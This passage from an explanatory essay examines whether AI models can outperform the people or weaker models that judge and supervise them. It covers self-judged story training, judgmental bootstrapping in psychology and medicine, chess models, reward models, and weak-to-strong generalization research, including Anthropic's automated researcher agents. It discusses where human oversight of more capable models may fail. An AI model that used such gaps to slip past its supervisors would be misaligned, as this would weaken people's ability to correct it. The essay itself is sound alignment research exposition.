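They then trained the model on its own judgements. For each prompt, the model wrote eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs. A story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The judge began with one criterion, whether the story fitted the prompt, and received another every 100 training steps, up to 13. The newest criterion always had half the total weight.

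The researchers added criteria gradually because a fixed target soon stopped being useful. When they trained models on one criterion, such as plot coherence, the models kept improving on it, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then declined. With the changing criteria, the model continued to improve for more than 1,000 steps.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.2's comparisons showed a similar improvement. Training also improved the model's results against larger models, raising its win rate against the untrained 8-billion-parameter version from 12.1% to 40.0%.

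This is good evidence for the mechanism. The judge and the writer started as the same model, and the judge never improved, yet people came to prefer the writer's stories to the judge's. But the experiment replaced human raters with a model, so it isn't a direct test of RLHF, and people still had to write the 13 criteria. Nobody compared the stories with the work of human writers, so the model may have improved from a weak starting point and still be well below a competent novelist.

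The results also depend on how the outside judge measures quality. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons on one test, but when it used a rubric, it scored them slightly lower than the original model's, at 40.0 against 40.8 out of 100. Human preferences provide a partial check, but the annotators agreed unanimously on only 70.8% of comparisons.

### When judging is as hard as doing

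A model can therefore do better work than its judges when they can recognise an improvement, as the backflip shows with human raters. In some tasks, raters can't recognise one. Christiano and colleagues' agent never learned to beat the first level of the game Qbert from people's choices, and they suggest the short clips were too confusing to evaluate. The agent could produce different attempts, but the raters may not have been able to tell which were better.

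Facts are often as hard to check as to find. A reader can see at once whether a history essay is well organised, but to check a date they have to know it or look it up, as the writer did. A lawyer checking whether a cited case supports an argument may have to repeat much of the research. On questions as hard as GPQA's, a policy would learn very little from the choices of skilled people outside the field. A mathematical proof is usually much easier to check than to find, but only for someone who can follow it.

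Comparisons can also get harder during training. In the summarisation study, the best raters agreed with researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest comparisons, which were between a rather random summary from an imitation-only model and the poster's own. The weakest raters agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same feedback-trained model. Once a policy stops making obvious mistakes, its answers differ in smaller ways, and raters who could easily reject its early answers may have little idea which of its later ones is better. When researchers discussed the comparisons with one another, their agreement rose to about 95%. But discussion takes much more time than a quick choice, and people who agree afterwards may still be wrong.

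## How can a model of a judge be more accurate than the judge?

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) found that MYCIN, a program built from experts' judgement, chose drugs for meningitis about as well as experts did. An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret, partly because it wasn't blinded. For this one, a physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. Five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that MYCIN received, with no time limit and any reference books they wanted. Together with MYCIN's recommendation and the treatment the patient had actually received, this made ten prescriptions per case.

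Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, evaluated the prescriptions. They wrote their own recommendation for each case, then marked each prescription as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. They didn't know who had written which prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were acceptable or better | Cases (of 10) where most evaluators accepted the prescription |
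|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 7 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, across just ten cases, so the safe conclusion is that it matched the specialists. The evaluators were also an imperfect standard. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin alone. The other four evaluators would have added a second drug and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable, so the case counted against MYCIN.

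None of the prescribers had worked on MYCIN, so the test doesn't show that the program was better than the doctors who supplied its rules. Those rules also drew on journal articles and hundreds of patients' records. But Yu and colleagues point out that a program can have an advantage even over the people it learned from, because it applies its knowledge systematically. A busy doctor may not think of a rare disease, but once someone had entered the rules for that disease, MYCIN would check for it whenever they applied.

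### Goldberg's psychologists

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, measured how much consistency alone improves accuracy. He argued that boredom, fatigue and distraction lead people to judge identical cases differently on different days. This random variation can only make them less accurate, so removing it should help, even when nobody knows the right answers.

His data covered 29 clinical psychologists and 861 psychiatric patients. Each patient had completed the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that gives 11 scores. Each psychologist saw only these scores and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed all the patients as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, and these diagnoses served as ground truth. The diagnoses were also human judgements, but they were based on more information than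 the 11 scores.

For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the 11 scores. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then checked both the psychologist and the model against the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than they were.

The models also did well on patients they had not been fitted to. When Goldberg built each model from only 123 patients and tested it on the other 738, the models still won 79% of the comparisons. When each was built from 86 patients, they won 72%.

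### The lens model equation

The result follows from an equation that psychologists had developed in the 1960s. It breaks down a judge's validity, meaning the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth:

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The terms, with their averages in Goldberg's study, are:

- *R<sub>e</sub>* (0.46) is how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis. It measures how predictable the task is.
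- *R<sub>s</sub>* (0.77) is how well a weighted sum of the scores reproduces the judge's ratings. It would be 1 for someone who applied fixed weights with perfect consistency.
- *G* (0.68) is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge's weights resemble the best ones.
- *C* (0.08) is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. A positive value means that the judge notices something useful that a weighted sum misses, such as a telling combination of scores.

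We can derive the equation by putting the ratings and the diagnoses on scales with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that their correlation is the average of their product. Each is its weighted sum plus a remainder, so multiplying them gives four products. The two that pair a sum with a remainder average zero, because regression leaves remainders that don't correlate with the scores. The two sums have standard deviations of *R<sub>e</sub>* and *R<sub>s</sub>* and correlate at *G*, which gives the equation's first term. The two remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − *R<sub>e</sub>*²) and √(1 − *R<sub>s</sub>*²) and correlate at *C*, which gives the second.

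The model of the judge keeps the judge's weighted sum and drops the remainder. That removes the second term. It also removes *R<sub>s</sub>* from the first, because a weighted sum is perfectly consistent with itself:

$$r_{\text{model}} = G\,R_e$$

With Goldberg's averages, the judge's validity is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.29. (He reports an average of 0.28; the difference comes from rounding and from multiplying averages.) The model's validity is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The model gains about 0.07 by being perfectly consistent and loses about 0.05 because it lacks the judge's insight into combinations.

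A model isn't automatically more accurate than its judge. It discards the judge's random error, but also any skill that a weighted sum can't express. The model is more accurate when the error reduces the judge's accuracy by more than that skill adds. Many of these psychologists would have expected the skill to matter more, since clinical lore held that the questionnaire should be read by looking for patterns across scores.

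### Averaging the judges

Goldberg also averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient and fitted a model to the averages. The table gives the main results. Its last column shows how often each method would give the higher score to the psychotic patient in a random pair of one psychotic and one neurotic patient. These figures are rough conversions that assume bell-shaped scores and equal numbers of psychotic and neurotic patients.

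| Method | Correlation with diagnosis | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 66% |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 | 68% |
| Model of the averaged ratings | 0.33 | 69% |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 | 70% |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 | 73% |
| Formula fitted to past diagnoses | 0.44 | 76% |

Averaging helped more than modelling, and modelling the average brought no further gain. The averaged ratings were already consistent, with an *R<sub>s</sub>* of 0.89, because one psychologist's random errors had little effect on the mean of 29 psychologists' ratings. By the equation, perfect consistency could add only about 0.04 to accuracy. The remainder now contained less random error and more real insight, so dropping it lowered accuracy by about 0.05.

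The model of the average is still useful because it is nearly as accurate as the full panel and doesn't require 29 people to read each new profile. It is also what most resembles a reward model in the study.

The best psychologist beat the panel, and the model of one psychologist reached 0.43. But Goldberg found no reliable way to identify the best judge without knowing the diagnoses. Someone who knows the diagnoses can fit a formula directly to them, as in the last row, and has less need for the judges' opinions.

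### What the model takes from the judge

The usual explanation was that the model extracts the expert's policy and applies it without lapses. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test of this. Dawes and a colleague replaced the judges' weights with random ones, drawn 10,000 times for each task, keeping only the direction in which each score should count. They also tried giving every score the same weight.

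| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The random weights did about as well as the judges' own, or better, and equal weights beat both. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which factors matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them. In these tasks, the model was more accurate than the judges because it combined the factors consistently, and the judges' particular weights contributed little. Similarly, the soybean pathologists could list the important symptoms but weighted them poorly.

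This weakens the parallel with RLHF. Somebody had already reduced each patient or student to a few relevant numbers, and the judges could say whether a high number was good or bad. A reward model has to learn which features of an answer matter from the raters' choices, with whatever help pretraining gives it.

### Later reviews

The method became known as judgmental bootstrapping because it seems to let judges pull themselves up by their own bootstraps. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, calls it a type of expert system that infers an expert's rules from the expert's forecasts. By that definition, the broad sense of knowledge engineering already included statistical models of judges. Armstrong found 11 comparisons of such models with the experts they were based on. The models were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one, and tied in two.

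In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined the equation with data from many studies and concluded that modelling a judge improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. If so, people can safely use such a model when they have no right answers to check it against, which is when they need it most.

Two larger reviews broadly agree, but differ on how much a model improves on its judge. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) gathered 259 tasks from 78 papers. The judges' average validity was 0.55 and their models' was 0.64. Most of the tasks came from laboratories. The models' figure may be too high because it was calculated by multiplying *G* by *R<sub>e</sub>* rather than by testing the models on new cases. The models' advantage was greater when the judges had less expertise and no chance to learn the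 task.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which judges received feedback, because feedback is rare in working life. In the remaining 52 tasks, models were more accurate than the judges 42 times, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the 95% interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10. They didn't consider this clear evidence that expertise makes a difference, but it suggests that a model of a skilled judge may add very little. In four weather-forecasting tasks, for example, the gain was zero. Forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, which probably makes their judgements both more accurate and more consistent.

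Armstrong found one clear case in which models did worse than the judges, who were Israeli army interviewers predicting which conscripts would succeed. The interviewers' predictions correlated with later disciplinary records at 0.230, and the models' predictions at 0.216. The interviewers had given credit for independence, though there was no reason to expect it to keep a soldier out of trouble, and the models gave that credit every time. A model removes a judge's inconsistency but keeps any mistaken belief that the judge applies regularly.

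Models can also miss unusual facts. The psychologist Paul Meehl's example was a broken leg. Similarly, a formula for picking racehorses that has no variable for lameness will ignore a horse's limp, even though anyone at the track can see it. A reward model is less prone to this problem because it takes the whole answer as input, but it may still misjudge something that was rare in its training data.

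### Majority votes

With right-or-wrong judgements, voting does the work of averaging. Suppose three raters each pick the correct answer 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. In general, for an odd number *n* of raters who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

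$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Eleven raters at 70% give 92%.

The gain depends on the raters making independent errors. If all eleven learned the same mistake from the same textbook, their vote on that question is no better than one rater's. Each rater must also be right more often than not, because voting reduces accuracy when most raters are wrong.

### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

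A model can combine people's choices in something like a vote, without anyone counting the votes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained small language models, of about 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Three of the models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively.

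The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above that of any player in their training data, but only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts the players would, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% divide evenly among ten blunders. A model that imitates them at a temperature of 1 plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it almost always plays the best move, because each blunder has a probability of only 6%. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, exact imitation can't beat the best of the players, since its average result is the average of theirs.

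In the 1000-rated model's games, they found that a low temperature helped a lot in a few positions rather than a little in all of them. This fits the idea that a low temperature mainly prevents blunders. The model's first choice matched that of Stockfish, a strong chess program, 30% of the time at the low temperature and 23% at a temperature of 1.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. Stronger players' moves were also less varied, at least in the common positions where this could be measured. If most players at some level overlook the same plan, choosing their most popular move won't correct the mistake. Zhang and colleagues warned that a model's ability to remove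 errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

The 1500 cap was specific to that dataset, and imitating better games can produce a stronger model. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a newer model that also learned only by predicting moves. It beat the 1500-capped model by 163 games to 7, with 30 draws, a gap of about 363 rating points. Its developers expected a large gap because the older model's data were capped, so the match doesn't show that the newer model surpassed its own teachers.

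### Other ways to combine what people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed up the chess work with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. The facts were invented, so the language model couldn't have known them beforehand. In one test, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had a false belief about each of the others. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but only around 20% at a temperature of 1.

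Most of these experts were wrong about most facts, but their wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer was still the most common. RLHF doesn't have this advantage when raters choose between two answers, because everyone who picks wrongly picks the same wrong answer.

Real people often share misconceptions about subjects they don't know. Abreu and colleagues therefore tried a second arrangement, in which each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Raters who have to judge every pair they receive can't limit themselves to what they know. A developer could get some of the same benefit by sending chemistry questions to chemists, or by letting raters skip a pair.

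In a third test, the model had to combine two facts when no single expert knew both. It succeeded 34% of the time without writing out any steps, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which words often occur together. When it could name the linking fact first, it succeeded more than 60% of the time. None of the experts could have answered these questions, so the model did more than remove their errors. All three tests used small models, artificial facts and imitation, so they show that a model can outperform its experts but don't measure how much this happens in RLHF.

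### Reward models compared with single raters

A reward model can average out mistakes even if only one rater sees each pair. If 1,000 comparisons between an answer with a safe dose and one with a dangerous dose are each judged by a different rater who is right 70% of the time, the training data will contain about 300 mistakes. If the model can tell the two kinds of answer apart, and the mistakes follow no pattern, the best fit gives the safe answers the higher score. The model then picks correctly on nearly every such pair, while its raters were right on only 70%.

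For the same reason, poor labels can still be useful. When Stiennon and colleagues removed choices that raters had made with low confidence, their reward models generally became less accurate. Leaving out the raters who agreed less with the researchers didn't help either.

But a reward model is far more flexible than Goldberg's models, whose eleven weights were too few to reproduce the occasional errors in a psychologist's 861 ratings. A large neural network can memorise individual choices, including mistakes, especially if it trains on them repeatedly. It averages out errors only to the extent that it learns what many comparisons have in common.

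The summarisation study's agreement figures, 66.5% between reward model and rater and 66.9% between raters, give some indication of whether this happens in practice. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and is equally hard, and everyone's mistakes are independent. Two raters who are each right with probability *p* agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so 66.9% agreement implies that *p* is about 79%. A perfect model would then agree with a rater 79% of the time, and a model that agrees 66.5% of the time is right about 78% of the time. On these assumptions, the reward model was about as accurate as a single rater.

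These assumptions are crude, because pairs differ widely in difficulty. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes one pair of summaries that split 22 raters 11 to 11 and another on which the raters were unanimous. If every pair were either evenly split or unanimous, no model could agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, but there would also be no random error for it to remove on the pairs with a clear answer. Either way, if a reward model agrees with raters about as often as they agree with each other, that is not evidence that its judgement is better than theirs.

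Other studies report similar levels of agreement. *DMoERM* (2024) puts the usual consistency of human preference labels at 60% to 75%. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) trained reward models on Stiennon and colleagues' data, and its 1.3-billion-parameter model matched about 65% of the human choices. With labels this inconsistent, even an excellent model couldn't get close to 100%.

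Comparing models with a group's verdict should be more informative, because the group's verdict contains less random error. The students who labelled data for *RMB* (2024), a test for reward models, agreed with one another 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. *RMB* also collected pairs on which three annotators all agreed, and AI judges matched the annotators on 76% to 98% of these, depending on the method and the kind of comparison. Pairs that produce a unanimous verdict tend to be easier, and a single new rater would probably do well on them too, so comparing these figures with the 70% doesn't show that the AI judges outperformed the students.

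There is also evidence that reward models don't average raters' votes as faithfully as the theory suggests. If raters split 60–40 on one pair of responses and 95–5 on another, the gap between the two responses' scores should be much smaller for the first pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that standard reward models gave similar gaps whether raters disagreed or agreed, even when the models were trained on every rater's label, not just the majority's. Such a model may still pick the majority's choice, but its scores don't reflect how close the vote was, so the policy trains on a narrow preference as if it were overwhelming.

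These figures don't show whether a reward model can judge better than a single rater. Testing that would require scoring the model, individual raters and a panel on the same new pairs, with correct answers established independently. Goldberg's study made this comparison for psychologists. His patients also stayed the same, whereas RLHF changes the answers that the reward model judges, so overoptimization could undo an advantage measured on ordinary answers.

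If the reward model won such a test, averaging might not be the reason. Goldberg's models used only 11 scores per patient, and their weights came entirely from the psychologists' ratings. A reward model also has medical knowledge from pretraining, so it may recognise a dangerous dose before any rater has marked one.

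## Can a strong model learn more than its weak supervisor knows?

When raters mistakenly pick the answer with the dangerous dose, a more knowledgeable reward model might still pick the safer one, or it might learn to repeat their mistake. This is hard to test with people, because the model has to be more knowledgeable than its raters while the researchers still have the right answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) replaced the human with a small language model. They had it label data for a much larger model, then checked whether the larger model became more accurate than its supervisor, an outcome they called weak-to-strong generalization.

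### A small model in place of the rater

The experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for a task. It then labels fresh examples and gets many of them wrong.
2. They train a large model, the student, on those labels alone, mistakes included.
3. For comparison, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy, called the ceiling, shows what the large model can do with good supervision.

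The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. The PGR doesn't show how large the gap between supervisor and ceiling was, so a student that is right 61% of the time also scores 0.5 if its supervisor is at 60% and the ceiling is at 62%.

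All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. They turned 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, into two-way choices. They also used chess puzzles, in which the model had to name the best first move, and reward modelling with data used to train ChatGPT.

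| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels |
|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even across very large gaps; often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1; almost never above 0.2 |

The student outperformed its supervisor in nearly every combination. But results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably work poorly for models far more capable than their raters.

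The "correct" labels in the reward modelling experiment were human raters' choices, so a PGR of 1 would have meant matching an ordinary reward model trained on those choices, not judging better than the raters. Burns and colleagues also didn't train a policy with their reward model, so they didn't test whether it would hold up against overoptimization.

Two remedies helped with some tasks but not others. In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap when trained by the same supervisor. Burns and colleagues therefore had the small model train a slightly larger one, which labelled data for a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. This improved the chess results but did little for language tasks and nothing for reward modelling. Training the student first on the text of the conversations, without the raters' preferences, raised the PGR for reward modelling by 0.1 to 0.2. Also stopping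 the training at the best moment raised it to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

### The confidence loss

Plain training pushes the student to copy every label, right or wrong. Burns and colleagues got their best results on language tasks by adding a second term to the loss, which makes the student more confident in its own answer even when the label disagrees. In simplified form, the loss is

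$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p, w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(p, \hat{p})$$

Here *p* is the student's probability for "yes", *w* is the weak label, and *p̂* is *p* rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target, and α sets the weight given to *p̂*.

Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 80% and the label is a firm "no". Plain training pulls that probability towards 0%. With α at 0.75, the two terms pull it towards 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1, or 75%, so it hardly moves and the student keeps its answer. If the label were "yes", both terms would pull the probability towards 100%.

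With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was smaller. That makes sense, because if a student is only slightly more capable than its supervisor, its own predictions are not much more reliable than the supervisor's labels.

### Why flawed labels can be enough

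The usual explanation is that the strong model already has the right concept and the labels only indicate which concept to use. A model that can write complicated code, for instance, should have some internal grasp of whether code does what the user asked for. The supervisor only has to show that this is the quality that matters.

A small model might sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable but take sarcasm literally. To copy it exactly, a stronger model trained on its labels would have to learn "favourable, except that sarcastic praise counts as sincere". The stronger model probably already has a simpler feature for favourable reviews, which fits most of the labels and is easier to learn in a short training run. This differs from averaging out random error, because the small model gets sarcasm wrong every time and more labels won't cancel the mistake.

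Two findings by Burns and colleagues support this explanation. First, larger students agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Second, training on the supervisor's flawed labels made the correct answer easier to read from the student's internal activations. The researchers measured this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those activations. Probes trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on the flawed labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

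If pretraining supplies the concept, a student with too little pretraining should fail to beat its supervisor. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on 154 checkpoints from one model's pretraining and 317 from another's. Both students had about 7 billion parameters and learned reward modelling for helpfulness and harmlessness from supervisors with about 1 billion. The earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 for one model, couldn't beat their supervisor. Later ones could, though their accuracy eventually levelled off.

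The same team found that students did better when a linear probe could read the concept more accurately, and the probe's accuracy accounted for up to 90% of the variation in their success. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the team froze each student and trained only a linear layer on top, so the student could use only information that a linear probe can read. The finding that success depends on pretraining is more solid.

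Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied mathematically what happens when training can change the features too. In their model, pretraining has narrowed the search for the right feature to a small region with *s* dimensions, but hasn't found the feature. They proved that weak labels are then enough to find it. The number needed grows roughly as *s*<sup>1.5</sup> and doesn't depend on the total number of input dimensions. The student also keeps its other abilities, some of which ordinary training on correct labels can damage. However, their proof guarantees no more precision than the weak model has. It is therefore a better explanation of why a student can learn from relatively few weak labels than of why it overtakes its supervisor.

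### The gain and the disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how large the student's advantage should be. Under certain assumptions,

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

Each model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

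The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. In a two-dimensional example, each model's predictions are a point on a plane, and the student can reach only points on the horizontal axis. The truth is at (0, 0) and the supervisor is at (3, 4). Training moves the student as close to the supervisor as it can get, which is (3, 0). The supervisor's squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, the misfit between student and supervisor is 4² = 16, and the student's squared error is 3² = 9, which equals 25 − 16. The student keeps only the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent.

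The result holds when the student can learn any average of two functions it can learn. This is true if training changes only the model's last linear layer. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to a loss based on KL divergence, which is closer to the loss used to train language models.

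The result also assumes that the student can represent the truth, or come very close. Developers can measure the misfit without any correct labels, but they can rely on it to predict the gain on work that nobody can check only if this assumption holds. If the truth in the example moves to (0, 4) and everything else stays the same, the supervisor's squared error is 9 and the student's is 25. The disagreement is the same size as before, but the student has now discarded something the supervisor had right.

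Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that even unlimited unlabelled data can't always distinguish these two situations. In one of their examples, a student trained by the same supervisor ends up better than the supervisor in one case and worse in the other, although the two cases look identical without correct labels. Some correct labels are therefore necessary, though often not many.

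Li and Cai also showed that the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. In another example, two supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 when it learns from one and 6 when it learns from the other. The student does better when it can't represent its supervisor's largest errors, because it then never learns them.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of language models on 15 datasets and found that the strong student gained more from its weak supervisor when the two made different mistakes. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which would reduce the gains from having one model supervise another.

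### Must the student be larger?

A student can outperform its supervisor without being larger or having extra knowledge. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) proved this in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* for two linear regressions with the same inputs and training rule. The teacher learns from noisy data, and the student learns only from the teacher's predictions. The student can outperform the teacher when the number of predictions it sees falls within a certain range. It learns too little if it sees fewer, and reproduces the teacher's noise along with the signal if it sees more. Within that range, it can't recover the teacher's function exactly, and under the right conditions what it learns contains more of the signal and less of the noise.

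So a student's success doesn't prove that it had hidden knowledge. It may only have filtered out noise, like Goldberg's models of psychologists.

The student's size still matters in some of these models. When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than its teacher, they found conditions in which extra labels helped rather than hurt, provided the student was large enough. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) showed that in simple two-layer networks, the student's error at best shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so making the teacher's error ten times smaller makes the student's a hundred times smaller. They also found conditions with no improvement.

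Too many weak labels can hurt complex models as well as simple ones. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training should copy the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of 0. In their experiments, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had seen the whole training set once. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, in its own mathematical framework, that training on weak labels doesn't lead to the right answer however much data there is.

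Removing the wrong labels doesn't fully solve the problem either. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that on mathematics problems, this can leave a poorer set of questions, so the student does badly on hard ones. Improving both the labels and the questions raised the PGR, in some cases to 1.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found much better ways for a strong model to learn from a weak supervisor. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that can write code and run experiments. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about 4 billion. The student had to choose the better of two chat answers. The training data came from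 two public preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test also included pairs from two other collections.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents proposed and tested their own ideas, and shared results and code. After another five days and a total of 800 agent-hours, their best method reached 0.97, which is almost as good as training on the correct labels, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

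One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, estimates where the weak labels are unreliable:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which of two answers is better. Use several wordings and show the answers in both orders.
2. For each pair, record how sure the weak supervisor was, which way the strong model leaned on average, how much its opinion varied between wordings, and whether the two models agreed.
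3. Use these facts to estimate how often the weak supervisor is wrong on pairs of that kind. Since the correct labels are missing, choose the error rates that best explain the weak labels, taking the strong model's opinion as a first guess at the truth.
4. Combine the strong model's opinion with the weak label by Bayes' rule, giving the label less weight where it seems unreliable.
5. Train the student on the resulting probabilities, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat once.

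Suppose the strong model assigns an 80% probability to answer A being better, but the weak supervisor labels B as better. On pairs like this one, the supervisor chooses B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The probability that A is better, given the label, is then (0.8 × 0.4)/(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 70%, so the strong model learns to favour A despite the label. If the supervisor were more reliable, with rates of 95% and 10%, the probability would fall to about 30% and the strong model would learn to favour B.

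Like the confidence loss, this works only if the strong model's own predictions are reasonably reliable. Other methods used the strong model's knowledge in different ways. One, which had a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the labels that best matched how the strong model already grouped the examples.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how the methods did on other tasks and on a production model:

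| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, same Qwen models | PGR of 0.94 for the best method, 0.75 for the second |
| Code, same Qwen models | PGR of 0.47 for the best method; the second made matters worse |
| Chat preferences, Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain of 0.5 points, within noise |

On code, 0.47 was still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The failure on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models, is harder to interpret because the sources disagree about which method was tried. Anthropic's summary says the team tried the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. But Wen and colleagues' technical account says the team tried the method for correcting unreliable labels, which had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

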